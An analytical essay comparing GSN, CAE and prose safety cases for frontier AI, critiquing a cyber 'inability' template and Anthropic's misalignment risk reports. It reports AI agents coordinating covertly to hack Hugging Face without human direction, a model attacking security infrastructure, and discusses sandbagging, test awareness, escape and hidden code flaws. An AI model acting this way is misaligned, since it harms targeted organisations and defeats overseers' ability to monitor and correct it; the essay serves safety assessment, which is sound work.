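| Deceptive alignment | Training that supervises the model's reasoning process | None | X% |
| Deceptive alignment | Study of the model's internals for signs that it knows it is being tested | None | Under X% |
| Deceptive alignment | Training the model to reason about safety rules | Two research publications | X% |
| Deceptive alignment | Monitoring and evaluations to detect unfaithful reasoning | Two research publications | X% |
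| CBRN | Filtering of training data | One research publication | X% |
| CBRN | Training on human feedback, plus a defence against jailbreaks | One research publication | X% |
| CBRN | Rules for the model in natural language | One research publication | X hours |
| CBRN | Monitoring of outputs | None | X% |
| CBRN | Tiered access for verified users | One government report | None |
| CBRN | Fine-tuning access for identified organisations only | None | None |

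Five of the ten solutions cite research publications and a sixth cites a government report. None contains a result for a particular model. Feakins and colleagues say they drew the evidence from existing research, and their argument is an illustration, so it would be unreasonable to expect finished test reports. The wording is harder to excuse. The solution about human feedback asserts that this training limits CBRN output by X per cent and that another technique further reduces jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). The one about natural-language rules asserts that they help prevent jailbreaks "and therefore" the output of CBRN information. Both are claims, and the second includes an inference that GSN provides no way to support at that point in the diagram.

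Citing a paper also adds a step to the argument that the diagram does not show. The paper describes a technique that worked on somebody else's model, so the developer has to argue that it works on the developer's model too, either because the two models are similar enough or because the developer applied the technique in the same way and checked the result. GSN has several places for that argument, including a goal, an assumption or another assurance claim point, but Feakins and colleagues use none of them here.

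The curly brackets and the letter X in the diagram make it obvious that numbers are missing, but it is much less obvious that a number from the cited paper would be the wrong one to fill in. In their text, Feakins and colleagues mention a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which safety training reduced scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A developer could convert that into a percentage reduction, replace the X with it and delete the brackets. The diagram would then look finished even if nobody had tested the developer's own model, because GSN uses the same circle for a test report on that model as for a paper about a different one.

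GSN deserves some credit for making this check quick, though reviewers still have to think to do it. All of the evidence is in circles at the ends of the branches, so a reviewer can list it in a few minutes and ask whether each item is about the model in question. In a long prose case, they would first have to find all the evidence.

### How much of the York critique is about notation?

More broadly, Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases borrow the name and notation of safety engineering but leave out much of its method. A safety engineer begins by defining the system and its setting, then identifies the hazards, reduces the risk from each, decides how much remaining risk is tolerable, and keeps records throughout. The safety argument comes out of this work, which continues until the system is retired. By contrast, they say, AI developers tend to start their safety cases from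 a finished model and call it safe because they cannot find anything wrong with it. They compare this with aerospace, where a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test planes failed to crash.

Clymer and colleagues justify safety cases partly by their use in other industries, as do Buhl and colleagues. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails if the AI versions omit what those industries do. That seems right about the appeal to precedent, but the AI arguments could still be useful for revealing disagreements, as Goemans and colleagues hoped.

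Very little of this criticism is about notation. Feakins and colleagues object to how the cyber template supports one claim in its CAE diagram, but their other complaints are about content and procedure, and redrawing the AI sketches in GSN would not resolve them. They think AI authors pay too little attention to a system's life before and after deployment. They dislike the idea of a separate safety case for pretraining, because the stages of development affect each other. They reject the proposal by Clymer and colleagues to turn parts of safety cases into hard standards, and they say that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected "risk cases".

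Clymer and colleagues are the best example of this, because they used GSN and are still one of the main targets of criticism. The criticism about covering the system's whole life is fairly accurate, since they say that they "specifically focus on deployment decisions". They do want auditors to keep monitoring systems after release and to withdraw approval if the safety case stops holding, so their main omission is the period before deployment, when the developer chooses the training data and methods. The criticism about hazard analysis is less fair, because their framework comes from an established engineering technique and its second step produces a list of outcomes to prevent. Feakins and colleagues themselves say that what AI researchers call a "threat model" appears to be analogous to a hazardous event.

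The remedy doesn't depend on GSN either. An author could present development, deployment and post-deployment as a CAE decomposition or as three numbered paragraphs. GSN might help indirectly, because York teaches it in a master's degree in safety-critical systems engineering, where students presumably learn hazard analysis too. But the benefit would then come from the training, and a trained engineer could write a good whole-life argument in prose.

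*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the same research tradition, says that work on general-purpose AI has focused almost exclusively on large-scale risks from dangerous capabilities. Habli and colleagues call this work essential, but they want developers to connect it with the more immediate harm that could follow when someone builds a general-purpose model into a safety-critical product. The safety case would then have to cover the wider system and the specific task, whereas Feakins and colleagues want it to cover more of the model's life.

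The York diagram does not meet this second demand very well, even though Habli worked on both papers. It gives two examples of an operational context: part of a critical transport system, or public access through an API. These settings have very different hazards. A model that helps run a railway could kill people by misreading a signal, even if it had no deceptive goals or knowledge of chemical weapons. Yet a developer could write "railway" in the context box and leave the two hazards that the diagram develops unchanged. GSN provides a place to record the context, but the author still has to work out how it changes the argument.

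### Three quarters of military aircraft

To show that GSN is well established, Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of UK military aircraft used a GSN-based safety case. The figure comes from the University of York submission, which attributes it to Adelard, a company whose safety case software supports GSN. The submission does not give the number of aircraft, the date of the count or a definition of "GSN-based". It is also unclear whether the 75 per cent refers to types of aircraft or to individual aircraft, and the two shares could differ widely if some types are much more numerous than others. Adelard had a commercial interest in the popularity of such diagrams, but its staff also helped develop CAE, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of GSN in particular.

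Readers of a "GSN-based" case may not rely mainly on the diagram. The *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), about a British combat aircraft, lists the GSN version of the whole-aircraft argument as a separate report by the defence company QinetiQ. The Tornado would presumably count towards the three quarters, but we learn little from that about whether the people who approved the aircraft relied on the diagram, the written report or both.

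Even if the figure is accurate, it shows only that engineers can write GSN arguments for large, complicated machines and that a demanding customer has accepted them. This is decent evidence that GSN is practical, but not that it made the aircraft safer or helped anyone find a mistake. York's submission does not compare these aircraft with the remaining quarter, or with the same aircraft before the change. Contractors may have used GSN because their customer expected it, much as AI authors used CAE because their colleagues had. Having a safety case does not guarantee safety, as the loss of the Nimrod showed.

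The aircraft record would be a weak guide to AI even if it included such a comparison. Aircraft engineers have decades of experience with how hydraulic systems and engines fail, so they can often say what a solution ought to contain. But in the York diagram, the developer has to choose between two published definitions of deceptive alignment.

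## The case for Claims, Arguments, Evidence diagrams

Supporters of CAE would start with the gap in the York diagram, which gives no defence of the step from published research to the developer's own model. In CAE that step would have its own node, with a side-claim attached. An author who draws such a node at every level has to ask each time what justifies the step.

Supporters would also argue that CAE is easy to learn. Adelard, which developed the notation, calls it "simple yet effective" in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, and Goemans and colleagues chose it over GSN for much the same reason. CAE has only three main kinds of box to learn, so readers can get sooner to the reasoning, which ought to be the hard part of reading a safety case.

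A CAE author can also draw a defeater, which is a doubt about the argument, beside the evidence it threatens, so a reader who looks up the evidence also sees the doubt. In a long text, the same doubt might appear thirty pages later under "limitations". *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a traditional assurance case as a "positive argument", in which every step helps to sustain the claim at the top. Someone reviewing a purely positive argument has to think of the objections without help. Since GSN now has challenges, defeaters are more of an advantage over prose than over GSN.

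Some users of CAE also report benefits. In *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, staff at the AI Security Institute, which helped write the cyber template, say that making the argument explicit made it easier to spot and discuss "areas of concrete disagreement". They say feedback on the paper had already revealed many of these, and that they could also see more easily how the argument might fail for future systems. Because they had actually used the diagram, their account is probably the best evidence for CAE in AI safety so far. But they don't list the disagreements, and they compare the explicit argument with the unspoken one that developers make whenever they point to test results, not with numbered text.

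### From "no unacceptable cyber risk" to a test score

Goemans and colleagues number their nodes by level, using C for claims, A for arguments, E for evidence and D for defeaters. The side-claim at each level ends in x. At the top is an objective for the whole system, which lies outside the template. They put it in words and give no probability, because they think a number would suggest more rigour than current tests can provide. Beneath it are claims about separate kinds of risk, including cyber, CBRN and loss of control, and they develop only the cyber claim. One path down from there goes like this:

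- **C1.1:** The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed.
- **C2.1:** It poses no unacceptable risk from conventional cyberattacks.
- **C3.1:** It cannot uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
- **C4.1 and C4.2:** It stays below a threshold on two suites of test tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them.
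- **C6.1:** It does so in a particular evaluation set-up.
- **C7.1:** It got a particular result in that evaluation.

(Level 5 is missing because it defends level 4.)

C3.1 is a risk model, which combines an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. The attacker here is someone like a data analyst, with some technical skill but little knowledge of security, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The AI model must not raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience. The developer writes several risk models and concentrates on the "easiest", reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to help with advanced ones.

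Nobody can safely test C3.1 on a real power station, so the developer uses proxy tasks instead. Here these are capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver has to find a hidden string. They are easy to grade because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. To set the thresholds, the developer would ideally measure how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only an internet search to help them.

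The developer then chooses how to run the test. In a human uplift study, people try the tasks with the model's help. This is close to what C3.1 describes, but it is expensive and hard to do well. In an automated evaluation, the model attempts the tasks itself, with or without occasional help from a tester. This covers an attacker who builds an agent around the model and lets it work.

Laying the argument out this way lets readers check each level against the next, and the levels don't quite fit. According to C3.1, the model cannot raise a non-expert to apprentice level "or above". But Goemans and colleagues' example of a claim that evidence could support directly is that the model did not score *higher* than the apprentice baseline. A model that exactly matched an apprentice would pass this test while doing what C3.1 rules out. A larger gap lies between a model's own score and what a person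 can do with the model's help. A model that scores below the baseline could still lift a non-expert above it if the person can handle the parts the model gets wrong.

### Where the side-claims stop

The template's side-claims differ a good deal in how much support they have.

| Side-claim | What it states | Support |
|---|---|---|
| C2.x | Conventional and novel attacks together cover every relevant attack | None; the authors call it logically true |
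| C3.x | The developer chose the right risk models | Risk modelling by outside authorities, or their review of the developer's own |
| C4.x | The proxy tasks and thresholds are adequate | C5.1 (tasks) and C5.2 (thresholds) |
| C5.x | Tasks and thresholds are the only aspects that matter | None; an assumption |
| C6.x | The evaluation set-ups address the risk model | Expert input |
| C7.x | The testers brought out the model's full ability | C8.1 (enough effort) and C8.2 (no deliberate underperformance) |
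| C8.x | Those are the only key ways to underestimate the model | None; an assumption |

When Goemans and colleagues defend a side-claim by breaking it into parts, they need another side-claim to say that the list of parts is complete. They split C4.x into C5.1 and C5.2, which requires C5.x, and the same happens with C7.x and C8.x. An author has to stop somewhere, so the three unsupported side-claims are not a serious fault in themselves. Whether they stopped in sensible places matters more.

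C2.x leaves a gap between conventional and novel attacks, although it looks like the safest of the three because Goemans and colleagues say the two are opposites. Their glossary defines conventional attacks as using techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", and novel attacks as using "currently unknown methods". A technique that researchers have described in detail but nobody has yet seen an attacker use fits neither definition. Defining "novel" as "not conventional" would close the gap, but C2.2, the claim about novel attacks, would then cover some attacks that a developer could have tested for.

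C8.x has a similar gap. The two listed ways to underestimate a model are that the testers fall short of what an attacker could foreseeably do with it, and that the model deliberately underperforms. Neither covers the case where, a month after release, someone invents a better way of using the model that the testers could not have foreseen. Goemans and colleagues worry about attackers who keep their improvements secret (D8.1), and the cautious thresholds they suggest would help here too. On C5.x, they mention that adding up scores on separate tasks may miss how skills work in combination (D5.2), which could well count as an aspect of the test besides the tasks and the thresholds.

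C3.x has some support, but it depends heavily on the assumption that easy attacks come first. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 30 per cent of Irregular's Medium challenges and 39 per cent of its Hard ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones (17 per cent against 14). These differences may be noise, or the difficulty labels may be slightly wrong. Still, they are a reason to doubt that what is easy for a person is also easy for a model, and the "easiest first" shortcut depends on something like that being true.

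The side-claims and defeaters made some of these criticisms easier to make. A reader who sees "C8.x" written down as a claim is more likely to look for a third item on the list. But a reader can find the problem with C2.x only by leaving the diagram and reading the glossary at the back.

The text around the diagram also contains some errors. Goemans and colleagues call two successive levels "Level 7" and refer to insufficient effort by testers as C7.1, a label they have already given to the test result. In the diagram, insufficient effort is C8.1. They use D8.2 for two related but different doubts, one about attackers with better private training data and one about training that fails to bring out a hidden ability. They also say the full diagram is in Section 5, which is the conclusion, when it is in an appendix. None of these errors damages the argument, but the labelling errors make the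 node numbers less reliable for identifying a particular claim.

### The dispute over novel attacks

Feakins and colleagues at York make only one specific complaint about the diagram. They object that evidence supports claim C2.2 directly, without an argument in between, and say that this misses a core part of safety case notation.

Goemans and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence for C2.2. They cannot test a model's ability to carry out attacks that nobody has thought of, so they rely on what the developer would do after release:

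- **E2.1:** The developer adequately monitors the model, its use and the wider threat landscape.
- **E2.2:** If monitoring turns up a new risk, the developer will revise the safety case.
- **E2.3:** The developer can respond effectively in an emergency, including by taking the model offline promptly.

The objection is weak as a point about notation. OMG's data model lets an author assert a direct link between evidence and a claim, and Feakins and colleagues attach solutions to goals in their own GSN diagram. Bloomfield and Netkachova's CAE blocks are stricter because they treat evidence incorporation as a kind of argument and give it a node. Goemans and colleagues could satisfy that rule by adding a node labelled "evidence incorporation", but this would not make their case any stronger.

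There is a better version of the objection, though. Evidence incorporation is for evidence that supports a claim *directly*, and these three items don't. They are all about the developer's organisation, while C2.2 is about risk from the model. They directly support the claim that the developer would notice a new kind of attack and react to it. Getting from there to C2.2 takes another step, which might look like this:

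- **C2.2:** The model poses no unacceptable risk from novel cyberattacks.
  - **Argument (decomposition):** The developer will stop novel attacks before they do unacceptable harm.
    - **Side-claim:** The developer can detect and respond to an attack faster than the harm builds up.
    - **Claim:** The developer will detect novel attacks. (E2.1)
    - **Claim:** The developer will reassess the risk. (E2.2)
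    - **Claim:** The developer will respond effectively. (E2.3)

The argument here depends mostly on the side-claim, which Goemans and colleagues left out of their template, although they included two doubts about it. D2.1 is that harm could happen faster than the people monitoring can notice and respond, especially with open models, which nobody can recall once others have copies. D2.2 is that developers have strong commercial reasons not to shut a model down.

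The best defence of the template is that a careful reader can work out the missing claim from D2.1, and that the text explains the reasoning and says a full case would need to deal with both defeaters. That is reasonable for a template but would be a poor defence of a finished case, because a developer could fill in all three kinds of evidence with policy documents and never say how many hours it needs. Feakins and colleagues also quote C2.2 as saying that the system "poses no risk" of novel attacks, which no amount of monitoring could establish, whereas the template refers to unacceptable risk. Feakins and colleagues picked out the right node, but there is a stronger reason for criticising it than the one they gave.

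### The template and the models of 2026

Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for models much weaker at hacking than current ones. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. The institute's capture-the-flag tasks have tiers much like the template's: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert tasks.

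The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

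For models like these, the template fails first at C4.1 and C4.2, the claims that the model stays below the thresholds. The template's task suites are hypothetical, so nobody has run these models on them, but it is hard to imagine a suite pitched at apprentice level that they would fail. Without C4.1 and C4.2, C3.1 has no support, and so neither do C2.1 and C1.1. A reviewer can trace this failure up the diagram in about a minute.

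C3.1 itself also looks very hard to defend. If a model can break into a hardened network without human help, a data analyst may need little more than a way to start it. The typical cost is well under the template's $1,000 budget, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median time of 15.4 hours is far shorter than "several weeks".

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Real infrastructure often has defenders, so C3.1 could in principle still be true. But the developer has the burden of proof, and the argument for C3.1 no longer holds.

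The institute also ran the tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the results don't reflect what members of the public can do. That matters a great deal for judging the actual danger, but the results still count against the inability argument. Goemans and colleagues define inability as holding "even absent any safeguards", so turning the safeguards off is the right way to test it.

Once a model has succeeded, everything under C7.x in the template stops mattering. That part is there to show that the test didn't underestimate the model, because the testers tried hard enough and the model wasn't holding back.

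GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy. If a developer had chosen that as the proxy task, the model would have stayed below any reasonable threshold, and this would have counted under the template as evidence of its safety. Yet OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. A more capable unreleased model was also involved and may have done the difficult parts. Still, the incident casts some doubt on C4.x, the side-claim that a model that fails the proxy task would also fail at the real one.

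The choice of proxy can make a large difference for stronger models too. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved none of its Elite challenges but solved 20 of 22 narrower tasks at least once. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could use the Elite challenges as its proxy and report a score of zero. Goemans and colleagues warn in D5.1 that evaluators may have an incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on. They suggest having outsiders validate the choice.

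None of this refutes the template as a way of arguing about weaker models. When the AI Security Institute introduced it, the institute said that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the thresholds, and that more capable systems would need other arguments, for example about safeguards. That is roughly what happened with OpenAI's Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and rested the case for releasing it on safeguards. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The cyber template has no place for such figures, because its conclusion is supposed to hold even if the model never refuses a request.

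### An attack with no human attacker

The July break-in also raises the question of which risks the template covers. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators examined how OpenAI's agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly. OpenAI described dangerous actions "that no human directed".

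Every attacker in the template is a person or a group of people, and the AI model's only role is to help them. The glossary's list of attackers ranges from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced nation state. No risk model of the kind Goemans and colleagues describe could therefore have included the July attack. They acknowledge this limit in their conclusion, where they leave AI systems that act autonomously to future research and call such abilities speculative.

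This arguably makes C3.x false. C1.1 is about cyber risk in general, which the glossary defines as damage resulting from a cyberattack, without saying that a human has to launch it. If C1.1 covers attacks by the model itself, then a list of human attackers is incomplete. Consistent with this reading, OpenAI named two pathways to severe cyber harm when planning Astra's safeguards: malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

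The alternative is to put the incident under loss of control, which has its own branch next to C1.1 at the top of the diagram. This seems like the better place for it, because the evidence needed is so different. After the incident OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. Astra is much the better hacker, so a test of ability would rank the two models the wrong way round for this risk. (The result has a side-claim of its own, which is that Astra didn't recognise the test for what it was.)

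If autonomous attacks belong under loss of control, C1.1 should be narrowed to the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk *through human misuse*. Otherwise the cyber and loss-of-control teams can each assume that the other has dealt with autonomous attacks. C1.X, the side-claim that the developer has identified all the major risk areas, is supposed to prevent this, but it is outside the scope of the template.

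Neither branch would have covered the July incident. OpenAI says that it happened during an internal evaluation and that the more capable model was never intended for release. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template to inform deployment decisions, and no model was being deployed. The models were being tested for hacking ability with some of their safeguards off, which is roughly how a developer would get the evidence for C7.1. Gathering evidence for a safety case like this one can therefore be dangerous in itself, but the case has no claim about whether the tests are safe to run. This is a strong argument for the York researchers' view that a safety case should begin well before deployment.

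The incident is also relevant to C6.x. Goemans and colleagues describe set-ups in which a model works alone, with a tester's help or with a human user. None of these set-ups includes hundreds of agents sharing what they have learned, and a model that fails a task alone might do better as part of such a group.

### Typed arguments and tests of understanding

Two papers from 2026 build on this kind of argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* credits the cyber template with making capability tests a central part of a safety case, and then tries to provide structures for many other situations. It sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types. There are five types of argument, for instance: demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based, and normative. It also has four patterns for recurring problems:

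- discovering a model's abilities by testing it;
- judging whether a system adds risk when there is no agreed right answer to compare it with;
- keeping a case up to date as the model changes;
- deciding whether risk is below a threshold.

The typology would probably have helped with C2.2. An author who has to say what type of argument links "we monitor for new attacks" to "new attacks pose no unacceptable risk" will notice that no argument links them yet. The library defines an argument as the bridge between what we know and the claim under investigation, so Feakins and colleagues could cite that definition in support of their view. But the types overlap by design, and an author could easily write "risk-based" without mentioning response times.

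The pattern for updating is more relevant to what happened in 2026. The library describes tools that would link claims to live results and update the case after each round of testing. A developer using them would learn the same day that a new model had beaten the threshold and C4.1 had failed, but the tools would not add an attacker that nobody had listed. The library's introduction to the notation describes only the three main elements, and so also leaves out side-claims and defeaters, the best reasons for choosing CAE. Its one real-world case study is about an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts, which tells us little about how well the templates would work for dangerous abilities.

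In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a safety case may look coherent without anyone understanding it, because companies are in a hurry and AI can now write much of the paperwork. Their method uses Assurance 2.0, a stricter version of CAE that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021. Assurance 2.0 adds requirements about how each step follows and how authors look for defeaters.

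One of their ideas is the "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that isn't literally true but is true enough to help people understand the system. They want authors to find these in a case and justify them through side-claims. The cyber template has several candidates, including the assumptions that easier attacks come first and that attackers are always human. The second was perhaps true enough in 2024 but clearly wasn't by July 2026. An author who had labelled it as a simplification would have had a reason to recheck it.

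Barrett and colleagues also provide questions for finding cases that are coherent only because they leave something out. One is whether a case becomes coherent "only by narrowing the system boundary". Asking this about the cyber template would have led fairly quickly to autonomous agents and internal testing, though that is easy to say with hindsight. In their main trial, about an imaginary robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, they examine the time between detecting a problem and responding to it, the same gap that D2.1 points to in the cyber template.

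The decision-maker then writes a statement, in the form of a small CAE case, that they understand enough to make the decision. For each part of the safety case, they say whether they could defend it themselves or are trusting someone else and, if so, why that trust is reasonable. For example, a board member might say about C8.2 that they cannot judge whether a model is holding back but have good reasons to trust the team that checked. They also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it.

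Some of the suggested tests of understanding rely on the diagram. In one, a reviewer applies a fixed set of prompts to each node, which would be harder to do systematically with paragraphs. In another, the decision-maker turns part of the CAE structure into a coherent narrative. According to Barrett and colleagues, this can expose structure that a person has "followed but not understood". The team, which includes one of CAE's main developers, is therefore conceding that someone can trace every arrow correctly and still not know why the model is supposed to be safe. They have not yet tried their tests on a decision-maker, so how often this happens is unknown.

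## The case for prose

A decision-maker who turns a CAE diagram into a coherent narrative, as Barrett and colleagues suggest, produces something close to a prose case. Supporters of prose can fairly ask why the developer didn't write that first. Both Goemans and colleagues and Clymer and colleagues already put much of their hardest reasoning in the text around their diagrams. If readers can't follow the argument without that text, it is arguably the safety case itself, with the diagram as a summary.

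In a paragraph, an author can weigh conflicting evidence, limit a claim to certain conditions, explain why an inference holds, and admit doubt. A box in a diagram has room for a short label, and an author who put a whole paragraph in it would still be writing prose.

Developers need this room because their conclusions are rarely a plain yes or no. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", while saying that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". A goal labelled "the risk is low" would not show how close the decision was. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), quotes Anthropic's similar admission that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".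 A CAE author could record the problem with the tests as a defeater, but would need more nodes to explain how confidence had changed since the last report.

### Three hypothetical cases and a real one

In 2024 Roger Grosse of Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting on their own. Grosse starts from an open problem, which is that nobody yet knows how to rule out certain threats once an AI system is good at strategy. Each sketch tries a different method:

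- **Mechanistic interpretability:** the developer studies the model's internal workings for signs of dangerous reasoning.
- **AI control:** the developer restricts and monitors the model so that it could not do serious damage even if it tried.
- **Incentives analysis:** the developer examines whether training would have given the model a reason to sabotage anything.

According to *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a forum post that announced the sketches, the document is full of disclaimers that it is not an official plan. Grosse says that none of the sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

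These warnings apply to the document as a whole, but the sketches also describe hypothetical evidence as though someone had already collected it. In one passage the imaginary developer says "we have run red-blue games", in which one team builds a deliberately misaligned model and tries to get it past the tests. A reader who saw only that sentence would think Anthropic was reporting a result. A general disclaimer also doesn't distinguish evidence that a developer could get next month from evidence that nobody knows how to get. GSN's hollow diamond would at least mark each unfinished branch, though it wouldn't show how hard each would be to finish.

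One commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the announcement wrote that their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe would halve if companies regularly published real safety cases this rigorous and detailed. Anthropic finished its first real one about a year later. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Samuel Bowman (2025) describes how six months of work, using information from hundreds of people, produced a 60-page report on Claude Opus 4. The work revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. Bowman also found that the usual approach, which relies on limits to a model's abilities, its alignment, or the developer's control over it, was inadequate for today's models.

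If no single kind of argument is enough to show that a system is safe, the author has to combine several partial ones and explain how they fit together. That explanation is difficult to put into the boxes of a diagram, which is a decent argument for prose.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic still writes these arguments as text, but divides the text into more and more numbered pieces. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) rested on three key claims. The corresponding part of its February 2026 report rested on four, and that of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests on eight. The August report runs to 186 pages and also covers automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons. Its section on misalignment is part essay and part outline, and is the closest thing to a safety case for a real frontier model that anyone has published in this form.

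The section is about a model that uses powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic considers eight pathways to serious harm, including doing deliberately poor work on safety research, putting hidden flaws in code, escaping to outside computers, and undermining decisions in major governments. The models covered are Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

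| Claim | Wording | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | 9 pages |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | 3 pages |
| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | 12 pages |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | 2 pages |
| 5 | Catastrophic harm from known or unknown context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | 10 pages |
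| 6 | Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Under 1 page |
| 7 | Threat modelling is sufficient | 2 pages |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Under 1 page |

"Covert capabilities" are the capabilities a model would need to deliberately undermine its developer's oversight without getting caught. "Pervasive" misalignment affects the model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, while "context-dependent" misalignment appears only in some.

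Claim 5.1 shows how much a careful author can do with text. It covers only harm that is reversible, comes from use inside Anthropic, and does not involve a model quietly doing poor work everywhere. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the reasoning as a chain. A model that wanted to cause such harm would probably have to try many times. Many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, so Anthropic would probably notice at least one and could then probably prevent the rest of the harm.

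A box labelled "harm is likely to be mitigated" would leave out the number of attempts the harm requires and whether it is reversible, both of which matter to Anthropic's argument. In a hypothetical case where monitoring has an independent 10 per cent chance of catching each attempt, it catches at least one attempt out of 20 with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The argument is therefore much weaker for harm that takes only one attempt, and it is also weaker if every attempt exploits the same blind spot. The restriction to reversible harm matters because catching the twelfth attempt does not undo permanent damage done by the third.

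In the same post, Anthropic also says it became less confident in Claim 3.2 after the Hugging Face break-in in July. Under Claim 2, it says it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and the AI Security Institute, an admission that a developer wanting only to reassure people could have left out.

### The same argument as a tree

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* also turns the argument into a formula. The expected harm is a sum of harm from different sources, and for each kind of misalignment it multiplies, roughly, how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely it is that nobody stops it. With Anthropic's claims in the right places, the top of the argument looks like this:

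- **Conclusion:** the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings is low.
  - **Misalignment that arose unintentionally, through one of the eight pathways**
    - Known misalignment: expected harm is low (Claim 2), and mitigation is likely (Claim 5).
    - Unknown, severe and context-dependent: expected harm is low (Claim 4), and mitigation is likely (Claim 5).
    - Unknown, severe and pervasive: it is very unlikely (Claim 3), and mitigation is somewhat likely (Claim 6). *No claim about how much harm it would do.*
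  - **Misalignment that arose unintentionally, through some other pathway:** threat modelling is sufficient (Claim 7).
  - **Misalignment that somebody engineered:** the risk is low (Claim 8).

Claim 1 has no place of its own in the tree because it supports so many of the other claims. Several of them rely on Anthropic having looked for bad behaviour and not found it, which is good evidence only if models can't hide it. If Claim 1 is false, Claims 2, 3 and 4 all lose much of their support. In the numbered list it looks like one claim in eight, although the nine pages of discussion suggest it matters more.

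This also means that the evidence for Claim 1 must not come mainly from failing to catch models misbehaving, or the argument would be circular. An author who drew every dependency in GSN would run into its ban on loops, a restriction that prose doesn't have.

Drawing the tree shows two other gaps. One is the harm that unknown pervasive misalignment would do, which the LessWrong post marks as "not mentioned". A cautious reader can assume that such a model would certainly cause a catastrophe unless someone stopped it, and the argument still works if Claims 3 and 6 are strong enough. But then everything in that branch depends on those two claims, and Claim 6 gets less than a page. On the post's reading, Anthropic is relying mostly on such misalignment being unlikely. That seems reasonable, but it makes Claim 3 the one to worry about.

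The tree also has no branch for unknown misalignment that is *not* severe. Perhaps Anthropic defines "severe" so that anything milder could never lead to a catastrophe. But in the first of its eight pathways, a model does slightly poor work across a lot of safety research, where each instance is mild and the harm comes from the total. Whether the three kinds of misalignment cover that pathway depends on the definition of "severe", and a side-claim about completeness is meant to address such questions.

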